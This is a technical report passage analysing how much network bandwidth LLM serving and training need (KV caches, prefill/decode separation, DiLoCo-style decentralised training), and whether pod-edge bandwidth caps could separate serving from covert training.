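For Llama 405B, the limit is 12.5% new tokens. In Meta's tests, the break-even point between sending queries and sending keys and values was about 5%. With 1% new tokens, sending queries took 0.90 seconds and sending keys and values took 1.02 seconds. Sending queries leaves partial results spread across the servers, and returning them takes an extra exchange that the system cannot overlap with computation. If the links are so slow that no communication can be overlapped, counting both the queries and the returned results puts the break-even point at about 6%.

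### Decoding from a very long text

Context parallelism slowed decode at Meta. The time per output token for a 128,000-token context rose from 46 ms on one server to 60 ms on two and 71 ms on four, because the exchanges added more time than the extra chips saved.

Tensor parallelism divides the cache by key-value head, and Llama 405B has only eight of those per layer. With more than eight chips, some have to hold copies of the same keys and values, so adding chips no longer shortens the time to read the cache. DeepSeek's single compressed vector can't be divided this way, so every chip needs a full copy.

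*Helix Parallelism* (Bhatia, More and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the cache by position in the text instead. Each chip computes attention over its own stretch of text, and the chips combine their partial results in one exchange. The same chips then regroup to split the feed-forward block or the experts. New tokens go to each chip in turn, so the cache grows evenly.

Helix's traffic between chips does not grow with the length of the text. For Llama 405B on 64 chips, each chip sends about 0.45 MB per token at 16 bits for the extra exchange, compared with 16 MB for the usual tensor-parallel sums. A bandwidth cap would therefore slow Helix mainly by slowing those sums.

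Bhatia and colleagues at NVIDIA simulated million-token contexts on up to 64 GB200 chips. Compared with the best conventional arrangement, Helix gave each DeepSeek-R1 user up to 1.5 times as many tokens per second, or served up to 32 times as many users at the same speed. For Llama 405B, the figures were 1.13 and 4 times. All the chips had fast links to one another, so the simulation does not show how Helix would perform with slow links. Newer models may also need Helix less, because their caches can be smaller. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's cache takes 5 KB per token, so a million tokens fit easily on one chip.

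### When long contexts need fast links

Long contexts can reduce the bandwidth needed for MoE serving because fewer conversations fit in memory. If 64 H200s share one copy of DeepSeek-V3, each chip has about 130 GB left for caches, enough for 453 conversations of 4,096 tokens but only 14 of 128,000 tokens. At 10 MB of expert traffic per token, each chip sends 4.5 GB per decode step with the shorter conversations and 140 MB with the longer ones. Those transfers take 91 ms and 2.8 ms over 50 GB/s links. At 1 GB/s, even the smaller transfer would take 140 ms.

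Choi and colleagues found the same effect but may overstate it, because they put DeepSeek-V3's cache at about 1 GB for 8,192 tokens, while the formula gives 0.58 GB. They also tested nothing longer than 8,192 tokens and excluded very long single requests.

Smaller caches have the opposite effect, because a chip can hold more conversations and so sends more data per step. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a chip could hold about 200 conversations of 128,000 tokens. This model uses six experts per token, so each step would send roughly 1.6 GB, which takes 32 ms at 50 GB/s. For large batches, *DeepSeek-V4* gives a rule of thumb that 1 GB/s of bandwidth is enough to keep communication from slowing down 6.1 TFLOP/s of arithmetic. By that rule, an H200 at half its 8-bit peak needs about 160 GB/s, close to the Berkeley estimate for the same chip generation.

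Fast links matter most when one user needs a quick answer about a very long text. Many chips must then work on the same input, and there may be no other conversations to keep them busy while they wait for data.

### Reusing the cache between turns

If a new request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, prefix caching lets the system reuse the stored keys and values and prefill only what follows. Any change to the text invalidates the cache from that point on. The request must also reach a machine that has the cache or can fetch it quickly, so operators usually try to route a user's next request to the same machine.

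A session might grow to 100,000 tokens over 50 turns, with 2,000 new tokens each turn. With full reuse, the system prefills 100,000 tokens in total. Without reuse, it prefills 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and so on, up to 100,000 on the last, for a total of 2.55 million, or 25.5 times as many. In general, a session of n equal turns needs (n + 1)/2 times as much prefill without reuse as with it.

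Two papers report measurements from large production systems. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 121 million model calls from Microsoft's office products. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses sessions collected from DeepSeek's training of agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks. In its set with the longest sessions, the average session had 157 turns, with a context of 32,700 tokens and only 429 new tokens per turn. The table also includes the Claude Code session that SemiAnalysis constructed.

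| Workload | Input already in the cache | Prefill without reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, chat | 27% | 1.4 times |
| Microsoft, coding agent | 50% | 2 times |
| Microsoft, research agent | 80% | 5.1 times |
| Claude Code, illustrative session | 92.6% | 13.5 times |
| DeepSeek, agent training | 98.7% | 76 times |

Better routing might have raised the cache reuse that Microsoft's systems achieved. When a research agent's next call went to the same deployment (one serving endpoint for a model), the cache covered 89% of the input on average, compared with 29% when the call went to another deployment of the same model in the same region. Calls that switch deployments may differ in other ways, but a productivity assistant that used only one model showed a similar drop, from 65% to 28%.

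### What random routing would cost

Under Lucid Computing's random routing, with at least 100 pods behind each router, a session's next turn would have at most a 1% chance of going to the pod that handled the previous turn.

In the 50-turn example with 100 pods, about ten turns would reach a pod that the session had visited earlier. Even if every pod kept every cache until the session ended, total prefill would fall only from 25.5 to about 22 times the minimum, because the old caches would lack all the text added since the last visit. Dozens of pods would also hold copies of the same session.

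Each pod could at least keep the instructions that many sessions share. *Learning Agent Execution for KV-Cache Management in Agentic Serving* (2026) reports that an agent's "anchor" blocks, which recur across its work, are reused 4 to 13 times as much as blocks of session history. But the history is much longer. In Microsoft's research agent, the median context grew from about 9,800 tokens on the first call to 68,000 on the thirtieth. Even if the whole first request were shared, it would cover only about a seventh of the thirtieth.

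The effect of losing caches therefore depends heavily on the product. Microsoft's chat service could tolerate losing every cache. If prefill used half of an operator's chips, the research agent's 5.1-fold increase in prefill work would roughly triple the number of chips required. Random routing would probably make a service with sessions like DeepSeek's uneconomic. Lucid Computing suggests letting a busy pod drop out of the router's pool for perhaps ten seconds, which would relieve overloaded pods but would not return a session to the pod that holds its cache.

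### Fetching a cache or keeping it in the pod

Another remedy is to move the cache to whichever pod receives the request. Fetching beats recomputing only if:

link speed > cache bytes per token × tokens prefilled per second

Arya and colleagues put this threshold at 1 GB/s or more for a model with 328 KB of cache per token. Through a 1 Gb/s edge, DeepSeek-V3's 9 GB cache for 128,000 tokens takes 72 seconds, and Llama 405B's 66 GB takes almost nine minutes. Recomputing DeepSeek-V3's cache would be faster, since the link delivers about 1,800 tokens per second, while LMSYS measured 26,156 tokens per second of prefill on a single GB200 chip, though with short inputs.

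With DeepSeek-V4-Pro's smaller cache, the same transfer takes about five seconds. That is acceptable for an occasional move, but all the chips in the pod share the link, and it could carry the caches for only about 25,000 tokens per second.

Even uncapped systems run short of bandwidth for stored caches. In Wu and colleagues' sessions, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to load about 22 GB of cache for every PFLOP of computation. Each server had eight Hopper chips and one 50 GB/s link to storage, which could load enough cache for 2.3 PFLOP/s, less than a third of the chips' 16-bit peak. The prefill servers' storage links were full, while the decode servers' were mostly idle. Their system, DualPath, loads cache through both sets of links and sends some of it on over the faster network between chips. This multiplied throughput by up to 1.87 in batch work and by 1.96 on average in live serving. At 22 GB per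 PFLOP, a 1 Gb/s edge could load enough cache for less than 1% of the computation one Hopper chip can do.

The practical choice is to store caches inside the pod. Lucid Computing's example rack has about 7 TB free on its AI chips once the model is loaded, 17 TB of memory on its ordinary processors and 4 TB of fast storage. The table shows how many 100,000-token sessions would fit if Lucid's hypothetical model had a cache like that of one of DeepSeek's models.

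| Place in the rack | At 70 KB per token | At 5 KB per token |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips' memory | 1,000 | 14,000 |
| Ordinary processors' memory | 2,400 | 34,000 |
| Fast storage | 570 | 8,000 |

Lucid Computing expects such a rack to generate text for about 1,000 conversations at once. Many more would be waiting for a tool or a user, since Microsoft's research agent ran the model for only 5.6% of a conversation's lifetime. At that ratio, about 18,000 conversations would be open when 1,000 are active, more than four times what the rack could store at 70 KB per token.

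Deleting idle caches could greatly reduce the memory needed. In Arya and colleagues' simulation, deleting caches after an idle hour cut the peak memory requirement by a factor of 3.6, while the share of calls that had to recompute their whole context rose only from 4.1% to 4.5%. Deleting them after an idle minute raised that share to 14.1%. When memory was limited to a tenth of what was needed to keep every cache in the busiest hour, deleting the least recently used caches forced 63% of calls to recompute. Compressing idle caches to 4 bits before deleting any reduced this to 13.6%, but the simulation did not measure whether compression made answers worse.

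More storage in each pod would make this easier, but it would also help an operator train in secret, so Lucid Computing wants inspectors to cap it. A stored cache is useful only if the session returns to it.

As a compromise, the router could choose a pod at random for each new user message, then keep the session there until the agent finishes its reply. Microsoft's research agent makes 9.4 model calls per user message on average, most of them seconds apart. If the 50-turn session consisted of five messages with ten turns each, the pods would prefill 300,000 tokens instead of 2.55 million, or three times the minimum instead of 25.5 times. But an operator could then send data to the same pod repeatedly while a reply was in progress, so the router would have to limit how long a reply could last and how much data it could bring in.

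## Running prefill and decode on separate machines

Many large services now run prefill on one group of chips and decode on another, and send each request's KV cache over a network from the first group to the second. This adds traffic between machines, but a pod cap interferes with it only if the two groups are in different pods.

### Why the two stages interfere

Prefill needs fast arithmetic. *DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that a single 512-token input could keep an A100 fully busy with a 13-billion-parameter model. Decode depends mainly on how fast the chip reads its memory. *Disaggregated Architecture for LLM Inference*, an IRTF slide deck on the serving system of Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, recommends NVIDIA's H800 for prefill and its H20 for decode. The H800 has about five times the H20's arithmetic speed, but the H20 reads memory about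 20% faster.

When prefill and decode share a chip, one long prefill delays the next token for every user in the batch. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect on throughput with inputs of 512 tokens, outputs of 64 tokens and a speed target for each stage. An A100 doing both jobs served 1.6 requests per second. An A100 doing only prefill could handle 5.6, and one doing only decode could handle 10. Two prefill chips and one decode chip could therefore serve 10 requests per second, or 3.3 per chip, about twice the rate of the A100 doing both.

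Separation also lets the operator use pipeline parallelism for long prefills and tensor parallelism for fast decode. *Beyond the Buzz* (Mitra, Borkar and colleagues, 2025) found that this combination worked well in simulations at NVIDIA.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mooncake*, describe how Moonshot's system handles a request:

1. A scheduler picks a prefill group and a decode group. The prefill group loads any stored cache that it can reuse.
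2. The prefill group processes the rest of the input, in chunks if it is long.
3. As soon as a layer's keys and values are ready, the prefill group sends them to the decode group and carries on with the next layer.
4. Once the whole cache has arrived, the request joins the decode group's next batch.

In DistServe, the decode group instead fetches each cache when the group has room for it, so finished caches stay in the prefill chips' memory during a burst of requests.

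### What operators gain

*Splitwise*, by Patel, Choukse and colleagues, describes one of the earliest systems of this kind and reports that sending the cache over InfiniBand added less than about 0.8% to the average request's total time. Its cluster designs reached 1.4 times the throughput of existing ones at 20% lower cost, or 2.35 times at the same cost and power.

DistServe served 2.0 to 4.6 times as many chatbot requests within its speed targets as vLLM, which at the time ran prefill and decode on the same chips. Moonshot first reported that its system, Mooncake, let Kimi handle 75% more requests. A later Mooncake paper reports gains of 115% and 107% on two types of chip, in a service running on thousands of servers and processing over 100 billion tokens a day. But Mooncake also stores and shares old caches across servers, so separation accounts for only part of the gain.

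Large deployments now commonly run prefill and decode on separate machines. LMSYS did so in its GB200 test, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes another system that does. On DeepSeek-R1, each Huawei chip processed 6,688 tokens per second in prefill and 1,943 in decode, at less than 50 ms per output token. Zuo and colleagues do not report how the same chips would perform without separation.

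Some services gain little from separating prefill and decode. Mitra and colleagues found the largest benefits for models above roughly 10 billion parameters with inputs much longer than their outputs. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) reports that for some workloads of mostly short requests, the overhead of transferring the cache outweighs the benefit of separation. Even Cerebras, which sells chips for separated decode, told customers that running both stages together is still ideal for most mixed workloads, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

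### How much bandwidth the transfer needs

The transfer keeps up with prefill if:

bandwidth out of the prefill group ≥ tokens prefilled per second × cache bytes per token

DeepSeek-V3's cache takes up 70,272 bytes per token, so a prefill pod that processes 100,000 tokens per second must send about 7 GB/s to the decode machines. A pod limited to 1 Gb/s at its edge can send the cache for only about 1,800 tokens per second.

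| Model | Cache per token | Tokens per second over 1 Gb/s | Over 1 GB/s | Over 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 240 | 1,900 | 97,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 1,800 | 14,200 | 710,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 5 KB | 25,000 | 200,000 | 10 million |

The last column gives the speed of one chip's scale-out link, which is more than enough to send the cache. At the 26,156 tokens per second that LMSYS measured on one GB200 chip, sending DeepSeek-V3's cache takes 1.8 GB/s, less than 4% of the link's speed. A full rack doing only prefill would send about 130 GB/s. Its network cards could easily carry that, but it is 130 times a cap of 1 GB/s and more than 1,000 times a cap of 1 Gb/s.

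The decode side needs similar speeds. A chip might serve 250 conversations at 50 ms per token, each with a 4,096-token input and a 1,000-token answer. Five conversations would then finish every second, and five new caches of 288 MB each would have to arrive to replace them, which takes 1.4 GB/s. Mitra and colleagues also concluded that the networks in existing data centres are fast enough. Huawei's system sends caches over its slower scale-out network, which leaves the fast links free for traffic between experts.

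Any per-chip bandwidth cap that allows efficient expert parallelism also leaves plenty of bandwidth for transferring the cache from prefill to decode machines. DeepSeek-V3's expert traffic is about 10 MB per token, more than 140 times the size of that token's cache entry.

The rule gives the average load for new text, so real systems need some margin. Zuo and colleagues warn that one link can become a bottleneck if all the decode chips fetch from the same prefill chip, so their system spreads the connections evenly. Reused caches can also add traffic. If the prefill group has stored 92.6% of an agent's input but the decode group has none of it, the whole cache must be sent between them, which is 13.5 times the traffic the rule gives for the new tokens. Keeping the decode group's copy between turns avoids this extra traffic. Moonshot's developers simulated a range of network speeds for their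 system, which moves stored caches as well as new ones, and recommended at least 12.5 GB/s. Below that speed, the simulated wait for the first token was much longer.

### Prefill in a different data centre

Moonshot and Tsinghua University studied how far apart the two stages can be. In *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), they measured how quickly eight H200s produce cache for several models. Four of the models are hybrids, in which most layers keep a small store that stops growing as the text gets longer, and only one layer in every four to eight has a full KV cache. The table gives the results for 32,000-token inputs and scales them up to a 72-chip pod.

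| Model | Type of attention | Cache output of 8 chips | Cache output of 72 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | conventional | 7.5 GB/s | 67 GB/s |
| Qwen3-235B | conventional | 4.2 GB/s | 38 GB/s |
| Qwen3.5-397B | hybrid | 1.0 GB/s | 9.3 GB/s |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | hybrid | 0.58 GB/s | 5.2 GB/s |
| Kimi Linear | hybrid | 0.48 GB/s | 4.4 GB/s |
| Ring-2.5-1T | hybrid | 0.32 GB/s | 2.9 GB/s |

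Even Ring-2.5-1T, a trillion-parameter model, produces cache on one server more than twice as fast as a 1 Gb/s edge can carry it. A 72-chip pod would produce more than 1 GB/s of cache with every model in the table.

The researchers then planned a service for an internal hybrid model with a trillion parameters. A cluster of 32 H200s handled prefill for long inputs, and a 12.5 GB/s link connected it to a cluster of 64 H20s, which handled decode and the shorter prefills. The best plan sent requests with more than 19,400 tokens to process, about half of the total, to the H200s. Sending the caches for these requests to the H20s used an average of 1.6 GB/s, or 13% of the link's bandwidth.

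This plan served 3.24 requests per second, 54% more than 96 H20s in a single cluster. The slowest tenth of users waited at least 3.5 seconds for the first token, compared with 9.7 seconds on the single cluster. The researchers measured the model's speed on real chips but calculated the bandwidth and throughput of the whole service from those measurements. Most of the 54% comes from replacing a third of the H20s with faster, more expensive chips. At equal cost, the gain is about 15%.

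A link capped at 1 GB/s could carry about 60% of this plan's cache traffic, and one capped at 1 Gb/s about 8%. The operator could reduce this traffic by sending only the longest inputs to the H200s, because the arithmetic grows faster than the cache as inputs get longer. For this model, though, increasing the input length from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens reduces the cache output per second by only 18%.

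### Getting a cache through a slow edge

Sending the cache layer by layer overlaps the transfer with computation but doesn't reduce the number of bytes sent. *Lynx* (2026) notes that this method stops working once the transfer takes longer than the prefill. In its example, a 23.5 GB cache takes about two seconds to send at 12.5 GB/s. At 1 Gb/s, it would take more than three minutes.

Compressing the cache helps more. *SmartGen* (2026) describes a system that sends only the cache entries each attention head selects as most relevant, and cites another, HACK, that stores each number in 2 bits. *ShadowServe* (2025) proposes compressing and decompressing on the network cards so that the AI chips don't lose time on it. Going from 16 bits to 2 would let a 1 Gb/s edge carry the cache of about 14,000 DeepSeek-V3 tokens per second, if that model stayed accurate with such coarse numbers. That is only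 about a seventh of what the 100,000-token pod needs.

Models with smaller caches could eventually make a 1 GB/s edge cap workable. With a cache like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, the 6-trillion-parameter model in Lucid Computing's example would need about 1.1 GB/s at the corrected prefill rate of 225,000 tokens per second per rack. Smaller models prefill faster on the same chips, so their cache traffic could still exceed the cap.

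A rule could also allow fast traffic in one direction only. The BIS example from 2023 required a 1 GB/s limit on either input or output. A prefill pod could therefore receive data slowly and send it quickly, and a decode pod could do the reverse. Caches would move from prefill to decode at full speed, but no two pods could exchange data quickly in both directions, which ordinary distributed training requires. Limiting every pod's output, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin's reasoning would suggest, would block the caches.

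This arrangement would add little repeated work. The decode pod could not quickly return the keys and values for its answer, so the prefill pod would have to process the answer again at the next turn, but the median answer in the recorded Claude Code sessions is only 444 tokens. Zuo and colleagues usually discard the decode cache of reasoning models anyway, because the next input omits the model's intermediate reasoning, which moves the final answer to a new position. The operator could no longer switch pods between prefill and decode as demand changed, unless the regulator allowed it to reverse the direction of the limit.

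### Chips built for one stage

Chip makers have started to design hardware around the split. In September 2025, NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill. The reference page *Rubin CPX* lists 30 PFLOP/s at 4-bit precision and 128 GB of GDDR7, which is slower than the memory in an ordinary Rubin. In *Another Giant Leap*, Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025) called the chip a game changer for inference. NVIDIA dropped the chip within months and, according to ServeTheHome, told reporters that it was concentrating on decode racks with chips from Groq's line.

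NVIDIA announced in August 2026 that these racks, called Groq 3 LPX, were in full production. daily.dev's *Inside NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* lists 256 chips per rack, each with only 500 MB of very fast on-chip memory. Rubin GPUs handle prefill and the attention part of decode, while the Groq chips run the experts. NVIDIA says the two kinds of chip jointly compute every layer, so the link between the racks carries data in every layer of every decode step, as in other systems that separate attention from experts.

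A slow link between the two racks would make this design pointless, since even 1 GB/s allows only about 800 tokens per second with a model like DeepSeek-V3. Ordinary scale-out links allow much higher throughput. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* lists a 400 Gb/s Ethernet port for every 16 chips, or 800 GB/s for the rack.

The Groq racks also show a problem with defining a pod by its number of chips. One rack has 256 accelerators, the maximum in the BIS example, so adding the 72 Rubin GPUs it works with would exceed the limit. Storing all the weights of a trillion-parameter model in on-chip memory, at half a byte per parameter, would take about four Groq racks.

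Systems that pair chips from different makers mostly send the cache between them once per request, which requires far less interconnect bandwidth. Cerebras and Amazon are building a system that uses Amazon's Trainium chips for prefill and Cerebras chips for decode. Cerebras expects it to provide five times as much high-speed token capacity. Fudzilla (2025) reports that Intel has shown a rack that uses NVIDIA's B200 for prefill and Intel's Gaudi 3 for decode. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and SambaNova team up on heterogenous AI inference platform* describes a similar design that uses SambaNova chips for decode.

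The bandwidth needed to pair different chips for prefill and decode depends on how much time the pairing saves. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) models prefill on A100s and decode on an older Groq rack, joined by 25 Gb/s Ethernet. Compared with using only the Groq rack, moving prefill to the A100s saved at least 2 ms per input token, while the transfer took at most 0.21 ms. At 1 Gb/s the transfer could take about 5 ms, which is longer than the smaller savings. Even at 25 Gb/s, the pairing was slower than A100s alone for requests with long inputs and short answers.

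A pod cap does not affect the transfer from prefill to decode if both kinds of chip are in the same pod. But if the chips themselves enforce a fixed set of chips that may connect to each other, an Amazon chip would have to recognise a Cerebras chip, so competing makers would need a shared system of signatures. A physical limit at the edge of the pod avoids this problem.

### Keeping both stages in one pod

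DistServe provides the best evidence that separating prefill and decode works when the links between servers are slow. Zhong and colleagues had four servers with eight A100s each, and only 25 Gb/s (3.1 GB/s) between servers, so their software sent caches only over the NVLink connections inside each server. For a 175-billion-parameter model, two copies of the weights did not fit in one server, so they split both copies by layer and put the same layers of each copy in the same server. The prefill chips could then send their keys and values directly to the decode chips holding the same layers. The transfer took less than 0.1% of total request time, even though the model's old design gave it a very large cache.

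The pod must be big enough to hold prefill and decode copies of the model in a suitable ratio. In *Prefill-as-a-Service*, the best plan for 96 H20s used nine groups of eight chips for prefill and three for decode. The table uses the speeds of those groups to estimate how the same chips would perform in smaller pods that cannot exchange caches.

| Pod size | Prefill groups | Decode groups | Throughput compared with one 96-chip cluster |
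|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 24 chips | 2 | 1 | 89% |
| 32 chips | 3 | 1 | 100% |
| 72 chips | 7 | 2 | 99% |

A pod of 32 chips loses nothing here because it happens to allow the ideal ratio. Other traffic needs different ratios. In one of Mitra and colleagues' simulations, 3.5 prefill chips per decode chip worked well when users tolerated slow answers, but 0.5 was better for the fastest answers. An operator can switch identical chips between stages, but only a whole group at a time, and large MoE models need bigger groups. If decode takes 32 chips and the traffic requires three times as many for prefill, the pod needs 128.

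In a pod too small for two groups, prefill and decode have to share chips. The usual method is chunked prefill, which *DistServe*'s tests also covered. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (2024) explains how the system cuts a long input into chunks and adds one chunk to each decode step, so users wait a little longer for every token instead of stalling for the whole prefill. But each chunk must read the cache of all the earlier ones. With ten equal chunks, the chip reads 55 chunks' worth of cache instead of 10.

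For a 66-billion-parameter model, DistServe handled 1.6 times as many code-completion requests and 1.8 times as many summarisation requests as a system with chunked prefill. An operator that had to run prefill and decode on the same chips would therefore need 1.6 to 1.8 times as many chips for the same service. Those tests are from 2024, and the difference is smaller for products with short inputs and long answers. Zhong and colleagues think chunked prefill may be the better choice for bulk work without a speed target.

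A ban on sending caches between pods therefore does little harm if each pod can hold several groups of chips. With one type of chip and pods of 72 or more, the loss is probably a few percent for models that run on eight-chip groups. The 15% gain in Moonshot's plan is a reasonable estimate of the loss for an operator that would otherwise combine different types of chip in separate data centres, and putting both types in one pod could recover much of it.

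## What training needs, and how close it can come to the cap

A pod cap can separate training from serving only if training has to send much more data across the pod's edge than serving does. With ordinary methods, training sends more than a million times as much. Published methods for training over slow links have closed most of that gap, and some kinds of training need to send very little data across the edge.

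### Exchanging gradients

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. A forward pass through the model's layers predicts each token, and a backward pass calculates the gradients used to correct its weights. In data parallelism, many copies of the model do this at the same time on different text. At the end of each step, the copies average their gradients and make the same change to their weights so that they stay identical.

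Scher and Thiergart calculated the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 128 groups of 128 H100s. Every 6.2 seconds, each group finished its share of a batch of 16 million tokens and computed a gradient for each of the model's 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, the group had to send about 812 GB and receive as much, or 131 GB/s in each direction. They estimated that the same group would need only 85 KB/s for incoming text when serving users, so training needs about 1.5 million times as much.

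That comparison holds only at the edge of the group. 131 GB/s divided among 128 chips is about 1 GB/s per chip, while the tensor-parallel serving example needs 18.5 GB/s per chip for 64 conversations at 50 ms per token. Training also uses tensor parallelism, and if the eight chips in each server share every layer, training with Meta's batch would need about 38 GB/s per chip for the sums in the forward and backward passes. A per-chip cap therefore slows training and serving to a similar degree, and only a cap at the edge of a pod can affect them differently.

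Ordinary data parallelism is far too slow under any of the proposed pod caps. With a limit of 1 GB/s, one exchange of Llama's gradients takes 13.5 minutes, while the chips compute for only 6.2 seconds between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) makes a similar calculation for DeepSeek-V3 over a home internet connection with a 60 Mb/s upload speed, and finds that each update would take eight days and pretraining about 5,000 years.

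### Fewer and smaller exchanges

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges much less frequent:

1. Every group starts with the same weights and trains on its own text for many steps, often between 30 and 500, without contacting the others.
2. Each group subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference summarises everything it has learned in the meantime.
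3. The groups average these differences and use the result to update the shared weights. The update includes momentum, meaning that it also carries on partly in the direction of earlier updates.
4. All groups continue from the new shared weights.

Exchanging once every 500 steps cuts total traffic by a factor of 500. This is not mathematically equivalent to ordinary training, so the model can come out slightly worse. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them one at a time while the chips keep computing, which avoids a burst of traffic at the end of each round.

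Developers can also make each exchange smaller. Quantisation stores every number in fewer bits, and sparsification sends only the largest changes. With error feedback, each group records what it left out and adds it to the next update, so it eventually sends small but persistent changes too.

Scher and Thiergart assumed that these methods could make exchanges 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller. Each group in the Llama example would then send 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. That is only about 150 times their estimate of serving traffic.

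| Limit at the pod's edge | Ordinary exchange, after 6.2 seconds of computing | Reduced exchange, after 620 seconds of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 13.5 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 1 Gb/s | 1.8 hours | 65 seconds |
| 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) | 75 days | 18 hours |

They therefore set the cap at 125 KB/s, which would make even the reduced exchanges take about 100 times as long as the computing. At 1 Gb/s, the chips could finish the exchange while computing and lose almost no time.

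The margin is smaller for mixture-of-experts models. A pod can serve many more tokens with such a model, but the copies still have to exchange gradients for all its parameters. For DeepSeek-R1, Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the gradients at 1.34 TB per step. With their rough assumption of ten seconds per step, that is 134 GB/s in each direction, about 93,000 times their 1.4 MB/s for serving. The same 10,000-fold reduction would bring training down to 13.4 MB/s, only about nine times the serving traffic and less than the 23 MB/s that a rack that only does prefill might legitimately need.

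Nobody had demonstrated a 10,000-fold reduction when Scher and Thiergart wrote. They multiplied results from separate experiments, including DiLoCo on a 150-million-parameter model and 117-fold compression in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. They called the adjustment rough and a large source of error. Sarbakysh and Moskvin later tried DiLoCo on their two servers, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, sent in bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 GB/s. That traffic was still easy to distinguish from serving, but they tested only a basic version of DiLoCo.

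### What the largest runs have achieved

Several companies train models over the internet, mostly to pool chips that belong to different owners. Their runs are the best evidence of how little communication is needed to train a model.

| Run | Parameters | Connection | Reported loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect (2024) | 10 billion | Internet | Chips waited 18% of the time |
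| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI (2026) | 72 billion | 110 Mb/s up, 500 Mb/s down | Chips waited 5.5% of the time |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, Google DeepMind (2026) | 12 billion | 2–5 Gb/s between four US regions | Benchmark average 0.3 points lower in tests of Gemma 4 models |
| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research (2026) | 8.6 billion | Internet | 37% fewer tokens per unit of computing power |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes the largest of these. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips, trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens. They computed for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged updates. Each participant sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096 weights. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so an update was 146 times smaller than one containing every change at 32 bits.

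By that arithmetic, one participant's update is about 2 GB. Uploading it at 110 Mb/s would take 143 seconds, and downloading about 17 such updates at 500 Mb/s would take nearly nine minutes. Lidin and colleagues report that the whole exchange took only 70 seconds on average. That time would fit better if the speed limits applied to each chip rather than to each eight-chip server, so the run may have used faster connections than the stated limits suggest.

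The average traffic does not depend on that question. Over a round of about 21 minutes, each server sent about 1.6 MB/s and received about 26 MB/s. Lucid Computing's cap of 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) would permit both. A 72-chip pod would do the same computing about nine times as fast and would need to receive roughly 250 MB/s, twice the cap. The cap might halve the speed of such a run but would not stop it. Under Scher and Thiergart's cap of 125 KB/s, each download would take three days.

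Covenant-72B, a large training run, cut outgoing traffic about 2,200-fold compared with ordinary training with 16-bit gradients. Scher and Thiergart had assumed a 10,000-fold reduction 16 months earlier, which is within a factor of five of that result. Incoming traffic was much heavier than outgoing traffic because each participant downloaded every other participant's update separately.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text. Covenant did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better training data could account for part of Covenant's score, so the comparison does not measure how much the slow links reduced quality. An earlier run by Nous Research, Consilience 40B, did much worse. The version Lidin and colleagues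 tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would give.

According to a more direct estimate cited by Epoch AI, going from one to eight groups in DiLoCo lowers model quality as much as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 groups, training would need about six times as much computation for the same result. That increase is large, but far below the 100-fold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted a cap to impose.

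Google DeepMind's recent tests found almost no loss of quality with eight groups. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, 2026) compares its method with ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks with the new method and 70.1% with ordinary training. Each group sends one of 24 fragments at every step, and a central program combines whatever has arrived without making the fast groups wait for the slow ones. In the paper's simulation with eight data centres, this reduced the required bandwidth from 198 Gb/s to 0.84 Gb/s.

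Google's main reason for this work was reliability. In ordinary training, one broken chip can stop the whole run. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, Google's system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can drop failed machines and continue. Douillard also mentions using spare chips in distant data centres and mixing chip generations. Large companies therefore have good commercial reasons to reduce training traffic further, whether or not anyone imposes a cap. In continuing academic work, *SPICE* (November 2026) reports that on slow networks, sending fewer values to more partners trains better models than sending more values to fewer partners.

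All these runs were small by the standards of the leading companies. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. It concluded that training at the larger scale over the internet was technically feasible, and that the main obstacle was gathering enough chips. A company or government with thousands of capped pods would already have the chips, so the small size of today's decentralised runs is weak evidence of a limit on what it could train.

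### Models too large for one pod

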